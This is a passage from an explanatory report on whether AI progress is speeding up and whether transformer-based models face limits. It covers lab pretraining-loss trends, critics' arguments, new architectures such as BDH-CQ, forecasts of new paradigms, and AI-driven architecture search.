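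Measurement problems could also explain part of the break. Mowshowitz doubts this but reports that the researcher Toby Ord is concerned about it, and that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the flat part of the curve but can't explain a break two years later. Another criticism is that newer models see more code in training, so a test on code exaggerates their general improvement. Ivanov tested open models on code, web text and a mixture of other text, and found that the choice of text made little difference to the results. This is some evidence against the criticism, although none of those models came from OpenAI.

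### Anthropic's loss changed less

Anthropic published its own curve in December 2026. 机器之心 lists the losses along with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
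| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

机器之心 says the curve steepened sharply in 2026, though part of the change comes from counting a model that Anthropic had not released. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, it fell at a rate of 0.043 a year, about twice as fast.

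That comparison is slightly biased against the earlier years. Internal models are ahead of released ones, so a curve that includes them only at the end will look steeper there. For example, another unreleased model had already reached a loss of 0.238 in August, before Fable 5.2 came out with nearly the same loss.

According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has probably fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the difference to the preceding years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up on delayed work. The companies use different test data, so the sizes of their losses can't be compared directly.

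### Why the capability indices didn't speed up too

METR found no sudden jump in the rate of improvement in 2026 in either the ECI or its own combined index, the MCI. We might expect to see one in these test scores if base models suddenly improved much faster that year.

In a note of December 5, three METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Both indices let models write at length, so a model that uses those tokens better can score higher with almost the same loss. The balance between the two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

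Suppose, for example, that better prediction adds 2 points to an index in one year and better use of tokens adds 14. The next year, better prediction adds 10 and better use of tokens adds 6. The index rises by 16 points in both years, even though better prediction contributes five times as much in the second.

For the total to stay on its old line, the gains from token use must have slowed around when pretraining sped up. That could be a coincidence, or OpenAI may have moved staff and compute from work on token use to pretraining. The two gains may also overlap. 机器之心 reports OpenAI's finding that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. A better base model may therefore write out less reasoning, which would save tokens without raising the score much.

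### Did each lab speed up only once?

The ECI's trend line follows whichever model is best at the time, so it can combine the histories of several labs. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist looks at each lab separately and finds that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI, whose models then held the lead for a while. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled, and Anthropic has since taken the lead.

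Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help its researchers build the next model. nostalgebraist points out that nobody explained OpenAI's speed-up that way, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. If each lab doubled its pace once, both could have done so for the same reason at different times. The obvious candidate is large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

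The timing is a problem for this argument. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the speed-up. The argument holds only if Anthropic began using this training at large scale months later, and the company hasn't published enough for anyone to check that.

Model size may also have contributed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores in several ways and suspects that scores jumped when the company introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, with a more moderate speed-up afterward. With the jump included, a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. dprkay attributes the steeper slope to Anthropic's use of Mythos in its own research. There are too few published points to decide between these accounts, and METR could not share most of the underlying data.

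### What a smooth line can hide

Of the two speed-ups, Anthropic's is hard to see in the overall ECI trend because OpenAI was ahead before it happened. The line of best scores bent once, in 2024, and then looked fairly straight while the lead passed from one company to another.

A line of record scores also can't go down. When a method fails, the lab keeps selling its previous model or a competitor sets the next record, and the failure doesn't appear in the line. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than o3 but scored lower, so anyone who followed only the records after o3 would not know that OpenAI had tried a different approach.

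Labs also tend to put more effort into whatever is improving models fastest. If gains from one method shrink, they have good reason to move people and compute to another. A series of methods with shrinking gains can then add up to steady growth in capability, but only as long as labs keep finding new methods.

Even a perfectly straight trend line would not show what caused it, because compute, spending on data, the number of researchers and the quality of their tools have all grown together over time. The shape of the trend is also uncertain. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four different curves to METR's results about equally well, and their forecasts differ widely.

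### Did a new architecture cause any of the breaks?

The 2024 speed-up probably did not come from a change in the sequence layer. It coincided with a change in training. A major improvement in the sequence layer is also unlikely because o1 had almost exactly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, and no lab announced such an improvement.

The cause of the 2026 break is less clear, because the base models themselves improved. 机器之心 summarizes Kaplan's view that better algorithms have contributed so much to capability in the past few years that total training compute is now a poor guide to it. "Algorithms" here could include a new sequence layer, better data or a better optimizer. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't announced a change of sequence layer, but they don't publish their architectures, so an unannounced change could be part of the explanation.

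A change of architecture might not be visible in the capability trend. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and that better software makes each unit of compute ten times as effective each year, which is Ho's best guess. Effective compute then grows 40-fold a year and doubles in a little over two months. A new sequence layer that helped as much as doubling compute would put a lab about two months ahead of schedule, and irregular release dates and noisy scores could easily hide that difference.

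Open models allow a partial check because their designs are public. Ivanov estimated that the best open models gained 13.3 ECI points a year, and this growth continued while Alibaba moved to hybrid designs and MiniMax went from linear attention to full attention and then to sparse attention. Growth might have been somewhat faster or slower if those companies had kept their old designs, but nobody tested that.

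The records also start too late to cover the most informative case, the move from LSTMs to transformers, which is the only change of sequence layer for which researchers have estimated a very large effect. Epoch AI's ECI data begin in March 2022, and the loss curves begin with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1. METR's series goes back to 2019, but the leading language models were already transformers by then.

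## Have transformer-based models met a limit that scale cannot pass?

Capabilities can rise steadily up to a limit, so the past trend can't rule one out. Several prominent critics think today's models lack something that more compute and data won't provide. Most of them want a new paradigm, although some would keep the transformer as part of it.

### Predicting the physical world

LeCun argues that language models don't understand the physical world. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he called them "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video or readings from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. He has also called the industry's expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). He points out that nobody has built a household robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere,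 while a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice.

One of his arguments is about data. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) gives his arithmetic. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which at three bytes each come to somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes

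A small child has therefore taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models have from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. But his argument is about the training data, and a transformer can also train on images and video. Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, too, because one moment of vision is usually almost identical to the next.

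LeCun also argues that video is harder to predict than text. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because the list of tokens is fixed. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and much of what a frame contains is unpredictable. In a film of a street, a model might predict where a car will be in a second, but not how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun says video generators get around this by inventing plausible details.

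His alternative is JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). It turns the visible part of a video into a vector and uses that to predict the vector for the missing part. Training compares the predicted vector with the actual one instead of comparing pixels, so the model can learn to represent the car and leave out the leaves. The designers have to stop the model from giving every video the same vector, which would make every prediction trivially correct. LeCun says the latest versions can detect physically impossible events in a video.

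This would be a new paradigm, because it changes what the network learns to predict, but the network could still use attention.

LeCun's claim is also narrower than "language models have hit a wall". According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he accepted in Seoul in October 2026 that predicting tokens works very well for programming and math, where sequences are predictable.

Transformer-based models are of some use even in the physical world. *RT-2* (2023), from Google DeepMind, took models trained on text and images from the web and trained them further on records of robots at work. The resulting model could turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's next movement. *RT-2* tested it on real robots, but in a laboratory and on simple tasks such as picking up and moving objects. The model was still far from one that people could trust to control a robot in their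 homes.

### What the 2026 proofs rule out

Critics have also said that language models can't plan or make creative leaps. According to *The Post-Transformer Era*, a newsletter article, LeCun thinks a model can't plan if it has to produce one token at a time. IT之家 mentions a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind which argues that language models can't replace human genius because they can't make creative leaps.

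Mathematics is a good test of both claims. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, according to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

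OpenAI had already used AI in September to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result. Systems that couldn't plan at all probably couldn't have contributed so much to arguments this long and difficult.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks need help from explicit symbols, meaning rules and variables that a program handles exactly. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but gives two reasons not to generalize from it:

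- Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it alone.
- The work relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built up over years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing like it, and in those fields a program usually can't check whether an answer is right.

Some mathematical problems need less human guidance than others. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those problems were less famous than the Riemann Hypothesis.

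Marcus's argument about symbols is stronger. The Riemann proof is a success for the kind of system he recommends, which combines a neural network with exact symbolic tools. But building that system didn't require a new kind of network, because Claude could write Lean code as text and a separate program could check it. If Marcus's proposal requires only this, the system around the network changes, and every layer inside the network can stay the same.

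The proof leads Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, to expect that the same methods will make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. He and Marcus both think these methods depend on checkable answers, but they disagree about how much important work has such answers.

These results are evidence against a general limit on language models, but less direct evidence about transformers, because Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published the designs of the models involved. If Claude used an unannounced sequence layer, the Riemann proof would show nothing about what a pure transformer could do.

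### Learning after training

Tworek used to think that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last piece needed for artificial general intelligence. In 2024 he expected that it might arrive in 2025, according to 机器之心. Test scores kept rising, but he saw that the gains didn't fully carry over into reliable work outside the lab. He explains that researchers write training tasks for the abilities they want and test the model on similar tasks, while real users bring vague problems and new combinations of old ones. A released model doesn't learn from its failures on its own, so people have to collect examples of them and train it again.

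Today, a deployed model can take in new information in two ways. One is in-context learning, in which the user puts the information in the prompt. This is quick and can't damage what the model already knows, but the new knowledge disappears when the conversation ends or the software compresses old text to make room. The other is fine-tuning, which updates the model's weights by training on new data. The changes last, but fine-tuning takes a lot of data and can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses earlier abilities.

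Tworek wants a third way, in which the architecture itself includes a learning mechanism that determines what to keep from each experience, how to connect it to existing knowledge, and when to change the model's behavior. He doesn't think reinforcement learning can do all of this. People learn to kick a ball by trial and error, but they learn mathematics largely by reading definitions, comparing ideas and thinking, often with no reward.

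A model with frozen weights keeps nothing from a conversation after the text is gone, however many parameters it has. This is the clearest example of a limit that scale can't pass, but attention isn't the cause, since a Mamba model, which doesn't use attention, also normally starts each conversation with an empty memory. Developers can work around the limit by saving notes for the model to reread and by releasing a new model every few months, but they can't easily give the model the experience an employee gains from years in one job.

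Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), emphasizes generalization. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalize much worse than people do. *The Post-Transformer Era* quotes him complaining that scaling has left the field with "more companies than ideas". He seems to want a new paradigm but has said little publicly about what it would be. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported speculation that SSI has a model that updates its weights while reading a document. Sutskever had not commented, so this is not yet evidence that anyone has solved the generalization problem.

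Google researchers have published HOPE, a design for continual learning whose parts update at different speeds. The fastest part learns from each prediction and passes error signals to slower parts, which adjust how the fast part learns. The slow parts are supposed to protect old knowledge while the fast part learns new things. *The Post-Transformer Era* says that the researchers tested HOPE with about 1.3 billion parameters, and that nobody has worked out how such a model should choose what to store for the long term.

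### Do people need a million times less data?

Sample efficiency is how much data a learner needs to become competent. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, estimates that people need close to a million times less data than language models do.

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million words over 18 years at 16 waking hours a day. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The gap is 50,000-fold for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 100,000-fold for LeCun's figure of 20 trillion, and a million-fold for 200 trillion, so a million is near the top of the range.

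Patel counts words, whereas LeCun counts what reaches the eyes when he says that a child has seen as much data as the largest models. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the video version of the essay, Patel estimates that including all the senses would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap to roughly a thousandfold. But he doesn't think the extra data explains human intelligence, because people who are blind or deaf from birth are just as intelligent without it. If he is right, the amount of visual data that LeCun emphasizes can't be what language models are missing, at least for general reasoning.

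Another objection is that evolution gave humans the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes, so the genome can't contain the equivalent of a trained network. Evolution may instead have found good rules for learning. Even if evolution did account for the first few trillion tokens of a model's training, it wouldn't explain why models still need so many examples of each new skill. Patel says companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples for a single skill, and the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning.

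The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives one reason for this. If a model writes more than 10,000 tokens and is graded only pass or fail, it gets less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. Next-token prediction instead corrects the model at every token.

Larger models do learn more from each token, so perhaps a big enough model would catch up. Patel's answer uses the scaling law with separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

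loss = E + A × N^(−p) + B × D^(−q)

When a developer divides compute between the two in the best way, the parameter term is q/p times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term at all. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1 + q/p without raising the loss, which means that the model could reach the same loss with less data by a factor of

(1 + q/p)^(1/q)

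With the 2022 values of p = 0.34 and q = 0.28, this is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. Developers often train smaller models on more data than this optimum and could save somewhat more. But no realistic choice of these numbers gives a factor of 50,000.

This is the most direct argument that scale alone can't close the gap, but it applies to only one kind of training recipe and doesn't identify which part of the recipe causes the problem. Changing the sequence layer has helped only a little so far. The Olmo hybrid reduced the training needed for a given MMLU score by a factor of roughly two, compared with a gap of 50,000. If people learn that much more efficiently, the difference probably comes from how they learn rather than from which layer carries information between words.

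Some readers think Patel compares unlike things. In a discussion that crescit_eundo (2026) started about the essay, one commenter argues that human learning should be compared with in-context learning, where a model can work from a few examples or even one. The commenter says this is enough to teach a model a new programming language, the same example Patel uses to show how slowly models learn. Backlist's *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* makes a similar point, accepting the number but saying it measures "the wrong loop".

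The objection is fair for a skill that someone picks up in an afternoon, but a person still has that skill the next week. A model can learn quickly in its context and then lose what it learned, or learn slowly in its weights and keep it. People can learn quickly and keep what they learn, so Patel's gap and Tworek's are partly the same problem.

The gap may matter less for business than for science. Patel points out that a lab can train a model once and use it in billions of conversations, so even very wasteful training can be worthwhile if the task is common. The gap matters more in jobs that keep producing problems unlike any in the training data.

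### What the new designs have shown

Zuzanna Stamirowska, chief executive of the startup Pathway, wants the most extensive change of these critics. Pathway is replacing the sequence layer, the way models reason and, eventually, the way they learn. She tells Lorica (2026), in the interview *What Comes After Transformers?*, that developers are "gluing" chain of thought (written reasoning) on top of a transformer, and that transformers are "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience".

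Pathway introduced its Dragon Hatchling architecture (BDH) in 2025. It uses linear attention with a very large number of artificial neurons, few of which are active at once. Jan Chorowski, Pathway's chief technology officer, says in Mila's *Spotlight on our Alumni* that the company designed it to learn continuously and sustain long chains of reasoning. The published results are more modest than these aims.

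Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* described the newest version, BDH-CQ, in August 2026. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. BDH-CQ reads the example pairs in order and updates its memory after each. It then revises an internal state several times using that memory, and outputs only the final answer. In principle, such a state can hold several possible solutions at once, while written reasoning has to spell them out one by one.

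With only 150 million parameters, BDH-CQ solved 118 of 400 puzzles (29.5%) with two attempts at each. The computing cost was $0.0007 per puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low setting, scored 34.2% at $0.04 per puzzle, or 57 times the cost. OpenAI then cut the model's price by 80%, which reduced the ratio to about 11.

That baseline favors BDH-CQ in several ways. Pathway trained its model specifically on this type of puzzle, while Luna is a general-purpose model that can also write code and answer questions. BDH-CQ's cost is the price of renting the hardware, while Luna's is a retail price. Elsewhere, the paper gives a cost of $0.00265 for the same score of 118, which would reduce the cost advantage over Luna to about threefold. Outside evaluators reproduced the score without access to the weights, but they also co-wrote the paper.

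Engdahl and colleagues gave the model examples of sorting two to four bars by length, then asked it to sort more bars. It was nearly perfect with five bars, but solved only 8 of 24 puzzles with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. In a separate run with eight bars, adding one eight-bar example raised its score from 0 to 13 out of 24. In 52 of another 160 tasks, each with three test grids, it solved only one or two of the grids, which suggests that it often hadn't learned a consistent rule.

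BDH-CQ also doesn't yet do what Stamirowska says transformers can't. Its weights stay fixed while it solves puzzles, and only its temporary memory changes. Transformers already do this kind of in-context learning.

Two earlier small models, HRM and TRM, also reason by repeatedly revising an internal state and a draft answer. According to Engdahl and colleagues, both models did well on Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles. But both had to train on the example pairs from the test puzzles, so each new puzzle required more training. This brought their costs to $1.48 and $1.76 per puzzle. A later billion-parameter model, HRM-Text, applied the idea to language and reportedly did well on tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics.

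All these systems are far smaller than the leading open models, some of which have trillions of parameters. Engdahl and colleagues write that BDH-CQ follows "Transformer-like scaling laws" in early experiments with 1 billion to 600 billion parameters, but they give no figures. Even if larger tests confirm this, the new design would improve with scale only about as fast as transformers do.

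## Would capabilities keep growing if the transformer were replaced?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues, against some people who expect language models to hit a limit, that needing a new paradigm doesn't mean human-level AI is a long way off. He grants, for the sake of argument, that language models will never reach human level, but still expects growth to resume where it stopped, at the same rate and after a short delay.

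### Why the delay might be short

Alexander argues from history that when a paradigm could no longer efficiently turn more compute into better results, a new one let scaling continue. While language models still improve with scale, labs don't need a new paradigm and won't risk pursuing one. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while labs try existing proposals until one succeeds. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up. Labs now have the chips and money to train a promising new design at full size almost immediately.

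So far, labs have had little reason to look for a replacement for the transformer. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, an essay on possible replacements, argues that pretraining is flattening. Its example is OpenAI's Orion, which reached GPT-4's performance after 20% of its training and gained less and less from the rest. But OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before, and Raschka takes this as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued.

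The candidates are less ready than Alexander suggests. Google's HOPE, for example, had only about 1.3 billion parameters in its published tests. "A few months" is realistic for a new sequence layer, since MiniMax moved its flagship models from full to sparse attention in eight months. A new paradigm might also need different training data, software and tests. Existing chips would help only if the new method ran well on them.

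### When might a new paradigm arrive?

Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long as it already has. In another essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he recommends this as the default assumption when we know nothing about the underlying process.

Suppose that T years have passed since the last paradigm, and that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the wait for the next one. More than x years remain only if less than a fraction T/(T + x) of the wait is over. The chance of that is the fraction itself:

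chance of waiting more than x years = T/(T + x)

The chance that the new paradigm arrives within x years is 50% at x = T, so the median wait is another T years. The chance is 25% at x = T/3, where the chance of a longer wait is 75%.

The right value of T depends on how big a change AI needs. LeCun accepts deep learning but not language models, so on his view T is measured from the transformer in 2017. Nine years had passed when Alexander wrote, which gives a 25% chance of a comparable change within three years. A change as big as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010, has a 25% chance of arriving within a little over five years. He points out that people who expect language models to reach human-level AI give similar dates, so needing a new paradigm is no reason to be less concerned.

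The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 3T, which is 27 years for a change like the transformer and 48 years for one like deep learning. A reader seeking reassurance could cite those numbers just as fairly.

The choice of milestone matters enormously. The table applies the formula to the later entries in Alexander's own list.

| Most recent change of the required size | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
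|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years |
| Written reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |

We can't test the rule against history, because a quarter of its forecasts would come true however long the wait was. Suppose someone had used it every year between 1967 and 2010 to name a date by which the wait had a 25% chance of ending. Only the forecasts made from about 1999 onward, in the last quarter of the wait, would have come true. The same fraction would have come true between 2010 and 2017. The rule can still mislead us if today is not a typical moment in the wait.

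Major advances may be arriving faster over time. Alexander notes that the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and that AI systems will soon add to it, so he treats the Lindy estimate as an upper limit on the wait. The waits in his list get shorter, from 43 years to 7, 5 and 2. But four waits are weak evidence of a trend, and people remember minor advances from 2022 better than those from 1985, which would make recent waits look shorter even if nothing had changed.

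A paradigm can also go unrecognized for years. Few people in 2018 would have called the transformer a historic milestone, and its successor may already have been published. The next big change also may not be the one that human-level AI needs. If two more inventions are required, the wait will be longer than the table suggests.

### Would growth resume at the same rate?

Lindy's law concerns only when the next paradigm will arrive. Alexander's claim about how fast capabilities would grow afterward needs separate evidence, and there is little of it.

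If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured imply that reducible loss falls by about 9% a year for their LSTM and 12% a year for their modern transformer. By this rough estimate, the move to transformers made loss fall about a third faster from then on. The ECI also rose faster after reasoning models arrived.

Both examples come from methods that labs chose to keep, so they may overstate how good new methods usually are. xLSTM had almost the same slope as the transformer, so it would have left the rate unchanged. The same rate is therefore a sensible middle guess, though the actual rate could be higher or lower.

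### A successor that fails every small test

Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that growth could stall because the right successor exists but looks bad in every experiment that researchers have enough compute to run. Since small experiments understate gains that grow with scale, a shortage of compute would make such a design harder to discover as well as harder to use.

If the exponents are the invented ones from before, 0.08 for the old design and 0.10 for the new one, but the two designs perform equally well at 10²² FLOP, then the new design needs only 40% as much compute to match the loss the old one reaches with 10²⁴ FLOP. To match the loss the old one reaches with 10¹⁷ FLOP, however, it needs ten times as much compute, so most researchers would abandon it after a test at that scale.

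The transformer did not have this problem. In the same study, it beat the LSTM by a factor of 8 to 29 in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so anyone with a modest budget could have seen its advantage. But this is only one case, and nobody knows how many good designs researchers have dropped after a poor first test. A partial remedy is to train each candidate at several sizes and compare how quickly loss falls as size increases. In the invented example, the new design's loss would be worse at every small size but would fall faster.

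Progress could also stall simply because nobody has the right idea. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for much longer than the transformer has existed and still don't agree on how it learns. The success of language models doesn't imply that one new idea would supply whatever they lack.

If pretraining stalled, capabilities would probably keep rising for a while. Ivanov estimates that limiting how far base models' perplexity could improve would at most halve the speed of progress, because developers would still have reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A pretraining stall would have a similar effect. But the estimate comes from years in which pretraining was also improving, and Ivanov is not sure it would apply if later training were the only way left to improve models.

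### A successor that needs very little compute

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects capabilities to jump instead. In 2025 he argued that language models will never be able to do things like found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He thinks a different kind of AI, modeled on how the brain learns, will be able to.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system that starts out knowing almost nothing. People with that one design invented farming, science and rockets, so a learning method with those abilities exists. Byrnes thinks it must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome.

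Byrnes expects such an AI to appear suddenly because it wouldn't learn by imitating human text. Language models became useful early because they could reproduce what people had already written. A system that has to work everything out for itself would be unimpressive for a long time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from scratch, needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but very little more to go far beyond it. Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. He also guesses that training could run on something like a single gaming chip, with a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022.

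If Byrnes is right, extending the capability trend would not predict the jump, because the trend is based on the best available models, and none of them would use the new method until just before the jump. Oversight focused on a few large data centers would miss it too, since by his estimate tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train such a system.

One objection is that very valuable technologies rarely arrive suddenly. Usually a weak version comes first, makes some money, and attracts people who improve it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier are rare, but he mentions a few, such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. The suitcase example differs from AI, though, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on improving suitcases.

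The hardware estimate is also doubtful. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming chip. Byrnes's much lower figure depends on his view of which of the brain's computations matter, and that view is hard to test without building the system.

Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids comparable to search engines and code libraries, but recent events have weakened that expectation. He gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have an elegant, undiscovered solution, and a mathematician has since proved it with Claude's help. If language models can help with that, they may also help find the next paradigm, and the labs that run the most of them would have a good chance of finding it first. Byrnes considered this possibility and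 thought it would change little, because the dangers that concern him begin after the discovery.

The case for some kind of jump is stronger than the case for Byrnes's version of it. People learn from tens of thousands of times less text than language models do, so there is room for a very large improvement. Suppose a lab found a method that helped as much as having 1,000 times more compute. If effective compute normally grows 40-fold a year, as Ho's best guess for software implies, the discovery would bring a little under two years of progress at once. That would be a huge event, but the industry has seen that much progress before, spread over two years. Byrnes's version is more extreme, because he thinks today's models could not match the new ones with any amount of compute.

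### A change that nobody can date

The transformer might also be replaced so gradually that no one notices when it happens. Kimi K3 uses attention in 24 of its 93 layers. Its successor might use it in 12, and a later model might store its long-term knowledge in some other way. Models could also start learning from experience in stages, first through memory that lasts from one conversation to the next and later through small updates to their weights.

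This scenario has the most evidence because it has been happening since 2024. Open models have repeatedly changed their sequence layers while their scores kept rising. It also suits labs, which can convert part of a trained model and test the result without paying for a full training run.

The transformer, the obvious counterexample, was a less sudden break than people remember. LSTMs already followed scaling laws for language, and researchers had been adding attention to them for years. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many researchers already saw attention as a way to train in parallel and carry information across long texts.

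The local minimum that Llion Jones worries about is a more serious difficulty. If every step toward a better design makes models worse, gradual change can't reach that design. Someone would then have to fund the whole jump at once, or growth would eventually slow.

### Can AI systems find architectures themselves?

Alexander, Byrnes and Jones mostly have human researchers in mind. AI systems can now do some of this work, and they can try many more ideas than people can. Older methods of automated architecture search picked the best combination from a list of options that people had written. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes a method in which a language model designs both the starting architecture and the list of options, and a conventional algorithm then searches the list.

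Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, removed the fixed list. Their system, ASI-ARCH, uses language models to propose a design, write the code, train a small model and analyze the result before trying again. It started from DeltaNet, a fixed-memory layer from the same family as Gated DeltaNet. ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. The researchers retrained about 150 of these with 340 million parameters and the best five with 1.3 billion, on 15 billion tokens.

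| Design (1.3 billion parameters) | Average accuracy on 14 tests | Tokens per second in training |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.0% | 5,063 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 50.5% | 4,959 |
| Mamba-2 | 51.4% | 4,476 |
| The five discovered designs | 51.1% to 52.0% | 3,426 to 4,168 |

The best design gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, nearly three times as much as Mamba-2 did. But differences of a point or less may be mostly chance, since Gated DeltaNet, which several of the strongest open models use, scored below plain DeltaNet in this test. Choosing the best of many designs also inflates the gains, because some will score well by luck. The five designs gained an average of 0.77 points on the tests that guided the search, but only 0.29 on six new tests.

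The comparison also used the same amount of training text for every model. The discovered designs train more slowly than DeltaNet, which could have trained on 21% to 48% more text in the same time. The main results don't include a transformer.

Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify the ideas in ASI-ARCH's 105 most successful designs. It traced 49% to published research and 45% to ASI-ARCH's own earlier experiments, and classed fewer than 7% as original. The designs can still be valuable, since human researchers also work mostly by recombining ideas. But a system that stays this close to the literature seems more likely to improve existing layers than to find a new paradigm.

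A newer experiment fixed some of these problems. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) set up a research team of 16 AI agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each agent received background material from a different field, such as dynamical systems or the statistics of noisy signals. In each round, one agent proposed a change to Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent fixed-memory layer, and two others reviewed the proposal. If it passed, another agent wrote the code and the team trained a model with about 150 million parameters. The agents kept private notes and shared their results. A selection rule gave more turns to agents whose ideas had worked, while still giving the others a chance.

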